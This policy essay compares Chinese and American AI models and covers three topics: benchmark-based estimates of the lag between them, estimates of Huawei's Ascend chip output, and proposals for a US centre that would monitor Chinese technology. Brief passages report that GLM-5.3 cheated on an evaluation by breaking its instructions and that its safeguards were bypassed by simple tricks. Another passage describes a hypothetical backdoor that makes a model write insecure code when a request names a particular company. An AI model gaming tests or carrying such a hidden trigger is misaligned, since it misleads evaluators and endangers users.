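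A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty, its odds of success are ten times better, so it succeeds ten times out of eleven. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and made a separate scale for hacking.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On the overall scale it was level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. On the cyber scale it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. On PortBench it scored 41.7 per cent, significantly below Opus 4.6. The first American model at that level must therefore have come out no later than about February 2026, so the lag in that kind of programming is at least four months and probably more.

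UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026 found a similar spread within hacking. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks, where it matched Opus 4.6, and seven months behind in long attacks on simulated networks, where it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months. An eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, puts it level with American models from August 2025. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025, which makes it about four months more advanced than V4 Pro. Yet outside hacking, the two models' scores in CAISI's table are within about two points of each other. Benchmarks that the table leaves out may account for some of the four months, but the evidence is not precise enough to support a lag quoted to the nearest month.

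Test results also depend on how many tokens testers let a model use. Lyptus Research, a group that measures AI hacking ability, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million. The length of task it could handle, measured in human working time, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A comparison of US and Chinese models at a small token budget could therefore miss much of what either can do.

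Release dates don't reliably show when a developer acquired an ability. One company may publish a model weeks after training it, while another holds it back for months of safety testing. A single model can also have two release dates. Kimi K3 became available online in mid-July, with its weights due eleven days later. The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. If Chinese developers release nothing for two months, the time since an American model first matched their best public model grows by two months, though they may have made great progress in-house.

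### Training for the test

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and the benchmark's questions can accidentally end up in the training text. Either raises the model's score more than its general ability. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private partly for this reason. GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench. Treating the scores as chances of success and converting them to CAISI's scale gives gaps of roughly 60 and 280 points, respectively.

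Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI responded by citing PortBench, its own uncontaminated test, on which the model did much worse. Training for the benchmarks behind Zhipu's claim would explain the gap, but PortBench may instead require abilities that GLM-5.2 lacks.

American models do not always win private tests. The White House argued in an April 2026 memo that models distilled from American ones only look comparable on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security researcher's response, describes ten hacking scenarios based on flaws that had never been made public, including an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, an earlier Zhipu model, did better than Opus 4.6 on these scenarios. The sample is small, but Zhipu could hardly have trained on them.

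Some models cheat during tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported on the security company Irregular's tests of Zhipu's next model. GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it got some of its correct answers by breaking its instructions. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu removed some of the safeguards against cheating when it scored the model, because they wrongly rejected valid solutions, and had a language model inspect the answers instead. That change may well be reasonable, but an outsider has to rerun the test before comparing Zhipu's score with anyone else's.

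### Estimates of the gap

Independent researchers mostly measure the gap between open-weight models from any country and closed ones, rather than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two gaps are similar because the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese and the best closed ones American, but the open-weight comparison would leave out a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and Barry applied a version of it to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has also published an estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Congress has heard looser estimates, such as one from an American AI executive quoted in the House Select Committee on China's DeepSeek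 report.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive quoted by the House Select Committee on China | April 2025 | Chinese and American AI in general | Closer to 3 than to 18 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 3 on average |
| CAISI, according to Digital Watch | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 on average |
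| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, according to The Decoder | 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 5.7 |
| Mozilla, according to Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American frontier models | 4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |
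| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

All the 2026 estimates of the gap are between four and eight months. Whether the gap is shrinking is less clear. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's overall average rose from three months to four, but a one-month change is too small to mean much.

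Newspapers often quote percentages instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent. These are differences in score, and converting them to months requires knowing how fast American scores were rising. On a benchmark where every model scores near full marks, 3 per cent may be the largest gap the test can show.

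### Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the six-month assumption

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as...* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically on security work and would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Zhipu's own scores against Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws (84.5 to 83.8) but well behind at building exploits (54.4 to 78.0), so the first comparison alone could misleadingly suggest that the gap had closed.

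On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Zhipu and has argued for restricting such models. But Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

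In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China cited the Anthropic and CAISI findings in a joint report. They concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

This measurement is weaker than it sounds. Barry estimates six to seven months for the same model, and methods disagree by much more than the difference between that and five. The five months are also approximate, because Fasano and colleagues counted back from their own report. The gap to Zhipu's announcement was about six weeks shorter. On the other hand, Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before it told anyone.

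The committees have better support for the word "safely". Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back so that trusted defenders could repair software first, and those defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. The head start was short, whether it lasted five months or seven, and it ended with a model that anyone can download. The committees estimate that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

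### Does CAISI have a stake in the result?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, and its political superiors have used its work for that purpose. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*. He also called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted", as Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A reader could fairly suspect that CAISI, working under Lutnick, would choose tests that favor American models.

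The best reply is that other people can check most of the work, because the weights and most of the benchmarks are public. CAISI also tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. It used Zhipu's recommended settings and a prompt Zhipu supplied for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower, and it reported that the model resisted hijacking unusually well. CAISI's estimate of the lag in hacking is at the low end of the range, which is not what one would expect from an agency trying to flatter American companies.

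CAISI's overall estimates of six and eight months, however, are longer than Epoch AI's average of four. PortBench may account for some of the difference, but outsiders cannot rerun it because CAISI must keep it private to prevent developers from training for it. CAISI also chooses what to measure and which results to headline. In 2025 it announced that DeepSeek lagged in cost, based on a comparison with one low-cost American model. The individual scores deserve more trust than summaries of this kind.

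### Beyond the reach of testing

American and Chinese developers may both have stronger models they haven't released, so the real lag may be longer or shorter than the lag between public models, and testing public models can't show which.

A model can also behave well in every test but badly in other situations. For example, its developer could train it to write insecure code only when a request mentions a particular company, and testers who never mention that company would see nothing wrong. Having the model's weights gives testers limited help, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can yet read like a program. The House committees found that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

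Scores also don't show how a developer made a model. After testing GLM-5.2, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not reply to Axios. A model trained on the outputs of American models could get the same scores as one trained without them, and answers that sound like Claude's could come from web pages that Claude helped to write. The American companies' records of who had been querying their models, and how often, would be better evidence.

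## Estimating how many AI chips Huawei can make

Chinese developers who can't get American chips mostly turn to Huawei, the electronics company that designs the Ascend AI chips. If Huawei can make enough, American export controls on chips will do China little harm, so officials and researchers try to estimate its output. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Market data later indicated that it shipped about four times that many.

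### What the Commerce Department said

TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the first to give the number, said early that month that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones. The figure can hardly be right if it includes smartphone chips, because Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones a year.

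On 12 June Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei or all of China (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*), but warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly.

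Kessler didn't say whether "capacity" meant what Chinese factories could make or what Huawei could deliver using parts from anywhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) restated the figure as the number of AI chips that China would make. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that Huawei could "indigenously" manufacture up to 200,000. Only the committee's version clearly excludes chips with foreign parts, which were probably most of Huawei's AI chips in 2025.

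### The two limits on output

A chip factory prints circuits on wafers, which are discs of silicon, and cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two of these dies in one package with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Each stack is a pile of memory dies that feeds data to the processor very quickly. Huawei needs both parts, so its output is the smaller of two numbers:

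wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Here is an example with invented round numbers. A company has 40,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, a yield of 40 per cent, and 2.4 million memory stacks:

40,000 × 60 × 40% ÷ 2 = 480,000

2,400,000 ÷ 8 = 300,000

The company can finish only 300,000 chips because it runs out of memory. Raising the yield to 60 per cent would let it make 720,000 if it had enough memory, but without more memory it can still finish only 300,000.

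Real forecasts also allow for losses and delays. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of 910Cs fail when Huawei's partners assemble the parts. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Wafers that SMIC starts after April therefore count towards the next year's output. TSMC, SMIC's Taiwanese rival, takes about three months.

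Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70 per cent of those dies worked, the same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies working. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which measure roughly 665 mm², and 35 per cent for the 400 mm² dies of its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. A standard wafer also holds about 140 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the larger ones. Huawei would therefore get around 50 working dies from each wafer instead of 14, without any improvement at the factory, but the Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C.

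### Where the inputs come from

Analysts estimate the number of wafers mainly from sales of chipmaking equipment, since each machine can process a limited number a month. Satellite images show new factory buildings, but not which chips a factory is making. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese factories wanted to expand from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000. He probably meant wafers a month, but even then his starting figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis's forecast.

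Taking a chip apart shows the size and number of its dies, the number of memory stacks, and often who made them, but not how many dies the factory threw away. SMIC keeps its yields secret, so analysts have to assume them. Patel and colleagues say they deliberately assumed low yields.

Company statements and leaks can fill some gaps, but they may count dies rather than chips. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would raise Ascend output to up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips. The projection included dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which carried the story.

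Customs data and the sellers' accounts help in estimating China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues counted 13 million HBM stacks that China had obtained from abroad. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the United States announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and enforcing them. At eight stacks per chip, the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

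### The TSMC dies

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

The following month the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and told contract chipmakers to check their customers more carefully. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

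A teardown can show who made a die but not how many more Huawei obtained. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the chips failed in assembly, Huawei would have used at most 2.8 million dies. If nearly all the TSMC dies worked, they could have supplied every Ascend Huawei shipped in those two years.

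Huawei's shipments in those years are therefore weak evidence of how much SMIC was producing. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that SMIC might have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, although a memory shortage would delay many of them. TechInsights opened a 910C in October 2025 and again found TSMC dies, this time with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company. That fits the council's view better, but Huawei may have used up its older stock first.

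### Who was nearer

The best check on the 2025 estimates is shipment data from IDC, a market research firm. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China that year, compared with Nvidia's 2.2 million, according to IDC data cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

| Source | Date | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, for the Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 (capacity) |
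| People familiar with Huawei's plans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 |
| IDC, according to The Decoder | 2026 | About 812,000 (shipments) |

Patel and colleagues came within 1 per cent of IDC's figure. They had an easier task than Kessler, since two-thirds of the year was over when they published, and IDC may have used some of the same industry contacts.

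Kessler's number is defensible if it covered only chips made entirely in China, though it may then have been too high, because China produced very little HBM in 2025. But TechInsights had found the first TSMC die eight months before the hearing, so the department had good reason to expect that Huawei would deliver more chips than China could make alone. Members of Congress needed the total to judge how short of chips Chinese developers were, and Kessler's number was far below it.

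### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and works this out from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

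The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same total as Epoch AI's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei plan. RTHK (2026), the Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that insiders described the plan in March, when mass production of the 950PR was still a month away.

Patel and colleagues had been much more pessimistic about 2026. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million chips, and that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They were close on Chinese HBM but didn't expect Huawei to design a major product without HBM, as it did with the 950PR. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei intends it mainly for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less. The formula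 assumes a fixed number of HBM stacks per chip, so it doesn't account for designs that use none.

Chan told Congress that China's main bottleneck was its capacity to make advanced chips, but based on Epoch AI's estimates, memory appears to be the tighter limit. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates would need 2.14 million working dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of the chips fail in assembly. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could allocate up to 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend, or 240,000 a year, each holding about 140 dies. The share of dies that work would have to fall below roughly 8 per cent before wafers limited output more than memory. If Epoch AI is right, blocking memory would reduce Huawei's output in 2026 more than blocking chipmaking machines.

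Huawei's expected revenue gives a rough reason to doubt the total of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be an average of $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would leave an average of only about $4,700 for the others. Either Huawei will sell fewer chips, or its prices are lower than Epoch AI assumes, or it is keeping many chips for its own data centres.

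*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Its chairman, Eric Xu, has also said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), but this is no evidence of high output, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that his company's share there had dropped to zero.

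Counting chips also overstates Huawei's output, because its chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million chips will have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Estimates in the argument over chip sales

In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) used Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips to argue against selling China Nvidia's weakened H20 chip. It reasoned that Huawei could make too few Ascend chips to supply Chinese customers who were refused H20s.

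In December President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200. He had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* noted that officials also thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. In six months, the administration's estimate had gone from at most 200,000 Ascends of all kinds for 2025 to a few million of one model for 2026. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

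John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, disputed both parts of this reasoning in a letter to Lutnick, pointing out that Huawei's system beat Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence and analysis behind the decision. BIS issued the rule allowing the sales that month. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, a million would provide slightly more computing power than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

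A high estimate of Huawei's output supports the case for selling US chips to China, because refusing to sell achieves little if Huawei can fill the gap. It can also support tighter controls on the memory and machines that Huawei needs. The administration intended the sales partly to compete with Huawei, but China rejected the H200 in favour of domestic chips, the White House adviser David Sacks said in Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

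The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposed the sales, published its assumptions. In its high scenario, Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, equal to only 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. The council said the 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. The mistake did little harm because readers can see from the published figures that the high scenario for 2025 came true and that Huawei was still far behind.

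Nobody outside the government can check "a few million" in this way. That would matter even more under the committee's August 2025 proposal, in which BIS would set yearly limits on chip sales based on an intelligence assessment of what China can make. Such an assessment could have put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips or at fewer than 200,000, depending on whether it counted those with TSMC dies. If it counted them, Huawei's evasion of the controls would have raised the limit.

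The government could publish its counting rules and a range for each input without exposing its sources. It might have to keep SMIC's exact yield secret, because SMIC could work out who revealed it, but the exact figure may not matter. In the invented example above, any yield of 25 per cent or more gives the same 300,000 chips.

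## The proposal for a national centre to monitor Chinese science and technology

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang want the US government to have a national centre with a permanent team monitoring all of Chinese science and technology. If such a team had counted Huawei's chips every year by published rules, it could have told Congress that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 left out most of what Huawei would ship. Hannas and Chang, now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both managed open-source collection on Chinese science for the CIA, so they know the work well and are naturally attached to it. Hannas first proposed the centre with three colleagues in September 2020, almost three years before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek.

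### The calibration problem

Hannas and Chang (2023) give the fullest statement of the reasoning in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*. They were answering three researchers, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who thought the United States was far enough ahead of China to slow down for safety. Hannas and Chang found that reasonable but asked how long the lead would last, and said that nobody in Washington could answer. They call this the calibration problem. How fast the United States should develop AI, and at what risk, depends partly on how fast China is moving. Officials who don't know China's pace may take risks to get ahead when the United States already is, or slow down just as China is about to overtake it.

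The argument works only if someone can measure the gap precisely enough to change a decision. Estimates for 2026 range from four to eight months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. A centre could probably have told Congress whether the lag was nearer to six months or three years, which would have been valuable, but its estimates could not have supported a policy that depended on a difference of a month or two.

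Hannas and Chang also explained why they doubted the American lead. A 2022 CSET study had found ten major Chinese projects building large models, and Ding himself had judged, in a paper he co-wrote, that the best Chinese models were not far behind. In their view, China could profit from applications without the best model, and it could buy, borrow or steal much of what it lacked. It was also paying for research into other routes to advanced AI, which few foreigners were watching.

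DeepSeek has since borne out the warning about fast followers. The other routes have mattered less so far. Hannas (2023), in *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*, described about 30 Chinese laboratories and centres working on brain-inspired AI, which tries to copy the brain's processes in software. He complained that the excitement over language models had obscured this work. Yet every Chinese model that has alarmed Washington since then has been a large language model. A centre with those priorities in 2023 might have assigned some of its best analysts to the wrong laboratories.

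### What the centre would do

The most detailed design is *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues. The memo proposes an independent body like the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. The centre would collect and analyse public material on foreign research, make forecasts, and advise the government on where to invest, whom to hire, which foreign partners to work with and what technology was leaking abroad. Federal departments, states and cities could all use its work.

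Chhabra and colleagues had two main reasons for keeping the centre out of the intelligence community. The first is that agencies that intercept messages or recruit agents treat open sources as an aid to their secret work and give them what is left of the budget. The second is Title 50, the part of American law that governs intelligence. They argue in the memo that this law makes sharing with outsiders harder and discourages net assessment, the comparison of a rival's abilities with one's own. CAISI, which is outside the intelligence community, makes such comparisons whenever it tests American and Chinese models side by side.

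In 2023 Hannas proposed a fallback, a separate unit directly under the Director of National Intelligence. This gives up part of the original argument, because the unit would work under Title 50. It would still have its own budget and would not have to compete with spies inside a larger agency.

The centre would also monitor technology transfer. Hannas divides transfers into legal, illegal and "extralegal" ones, whose legality can't be determined because nobody monitors them. The third group includes recruitment websites, alumni associations and more than 900 Chinese centres that turn foreign know-how into products or weapons. Public records can reveal a lot about this activity. In 2020 Hannas identified more than a hundred members of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment scheme, who were supporting Chinese AI programmes, although the sponsor had tried to obscure their identities.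 But identifying members doesn't show what they took to China or whether it was useful.

The existing agencies would continue to collect secret intelligence. Hannas asked Congress to order them to watch for signs of illegal and extralegal transfers, and the centre would supply the context. In practice, the agencies and the centre would need each other's information. The NSA can use a patent or a job advertisement to decide whose messages deserve attention, and an open-source analyst can use an intercepted message to learn which of fifty papers describes a system that works. Some of the centre's staff would therefore need security clearances, even if everything the centre published came from public material.

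Hannas and Chang gave no budget or headcount for the centre. They said that congressional committees liked the idea but found it hard to carry out, mainly because of "ownership". No department wants to pay for a centre that serves all of them, and no single committee of Congress would oversee it.

### China's system as a model

Hannas and Chang got much of the idea from China, which in 1956 built a national system for collecting foreign scientific documents. CSET's January 2021 study of the system describes a network of separate but connected organisations at every level of government. These organisations helped China develop nuclear and other strategic weapons, and its leaders still rely on them for national decisions. Chinese uses one word, *qingbao*, for both "information" and "intelligence", which may be why officials there never came to see public material as second best. Hannas's *Testimony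 before the Senate Small Business and Entrepreneurship Committee* adds that the work is an academic discipline in China, with its own degrees, manuals and journals.

The number of people who do this work is less clear. CSET gave a figure of about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, which comes from a 2019 Chinese journal article. Chhabra and colleagues gave a figure of more than 60,000 collectors and analysts. Their figure may be smaller because it leaves out field operatives, but neither document reconciles the two.

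Hannas and Chang compare the 100,000 with the "probably fewer than 100" Americans who can analyse Chinese technology in Chinese. This comparison overstates the gap, because China's total includes people who follow every foreign country and serve provincial as well as national government, while the American figure is a guess at the number of specialists on a single country. It also leaves out American librarians, patent examiners and market researchers who do similar work under other job titles. Still, even if the true number of specialists is five times the guess, the United States has fewer than 500 across all fields of Chinese science.

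Another difference is that China's system finds foreign technology so that Chinese institutes and companies can acquire it, while the American centre would mostly write for officials. People who will build something from a document have a strong reason to read it closely. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, described a use closer to China's when he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 2022 that monitoring could help the United States adopt new capabilities quickly. His argument has become stronger as Chinese developers have published more of their methods.

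### Other plans

The main rival proposal comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation whose leaders include Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) proposed a public-private partnership for open sources as a first step, while the government worked towards a dedicated open-source body. Companies already hold much of the data and have better tools for searching it, so a partnership could start sooner than a new agency. But it would cover every subject open to such research, and Chinese technology might again get the lowest priority.

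Others would strengthen existing agencies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) recommended making the Commerce Department a member of the intelligence community and giving it a centre to combine public and proprietary data on industry. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to judge foreign buyers, would have gained most.

Some proposals call only for a published report. *America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"* (Kakutani, 2025) called for a survey of Chinese technology based on open sources and declassified intelligence. Kakutani, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, blamed the poor quality of the debate in Washington on a lack of agreed facts. A published survey would have helped in the argument over Huawei, where officials and members of Congress used estimates that differed by a factor of ten or more.

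In 2023 Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare American and foreign technology. Hannas and Chang cited this bill. The House's intelligence bill for 2026, H.R. 5167, provided for net assessments of China and a manager for all intelligence work on China, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. That manager would have belonged to the National Intelligence Management Council. S. 4615 would now repeal the council's legal basis.

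| Proposal | Form | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues, 2020 | Independent agency | Open sources |
| CNAS, 2021 | Data centre inside the Commerce Department | Public and proprietary data |
| Hannas, 2023 | Centre outside the intelligence community, or a unit under its Director | Open sources |
| Usher and colleagues, 2024 | Public-private partnership, then an open-source body | Public and commercial data |
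| H.R. 5167, 2025 | China manager under the Director of National Intelligence | Reporting from all the agencies |
| Kakutani, 2025 | Published survey | Open sources and declassified intelligence |

None of these is an office solely for foreign AI. The closest are the dedicated team that the Institute for Progress has described and the Cipher Brief's plan to enlarge a small office under the Director. S. 4615 would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but none of the eleven sections in its AI title would create anything similar for Chinese AI.

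Usher and colleagues observed that American intelligence usually changes after a failure, a foreign crisis, pressure from Congress or a change of leadership. R1's release on inauguration day combined two of these. Almost two years later, Congress has not created the centre that Hannas proposed, so a surprise that costs investors money may not be enough to prompt change.

The main argument for a new body is that existing agencies will always neglect open sources, and the record supports this. A commission that Congress set up found in 2013 that the agencies mostly ignored foreign civilian research, and that their focus on secret sources kept them from using public ones well. Ten years later, Hannas and Chang said neither problem had improved. But a new agency would take years to hire, clear and house its staff, and Chinese AI would change a great deal in that time. A small unit inside an existing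 body, perhaps next to CAISI, could begin sooner. It would need a separate budget line, or its host would eventually spend the money on something else.

### What a unit for AI would need

Staffing would be the hardest part. The unit would need analysts who read Chinese and understand machine learning well enough to notice, for example, that the V3 report mentioned an unreleased reasoning model. Few people have both skills, and AI companies pay them far more than the government can. Pairing a linguist with an engineer is a reasonable substitute. AI can also do much of the translating and sorting, and Usher and colleagues recommended adapting models for such work. That weakens the argument based on China's 100,000 collectors, many of whom do reading that software can now do quickly. A person must still judge whether a boast in a Chinese press release is routine or new.

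The second requirement is compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. With some working space, the unit would want three servers of eight chips. If it rented them at $3 per chip-hour (an assumed price):

24 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $630,000 a year

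That is affordable, and CAISI already runs such tests. Checking whether a published training method works as described costs more, because the unit would have to train a model. Repeating V3's final training run would cost several million dollars, although smaller experiments could test many of its methods.

Data licences would cost less than staff, but getting them would take patience, because most Chinese academic databases, company registers and tender archives are commercial products whose owners can refuse an American government customer or cut one off. The unit should therefore save copies of the material it reads on the day of publication. It would also need secret reporting on the few questions that public material can't settle, such as how many chips a laboratory has or what it is training now. A few staff with security clearances would need to be able to put these questions to the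 NSA and CIA and get answers within weeks.

The unit should also make regular forecasts and score them. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

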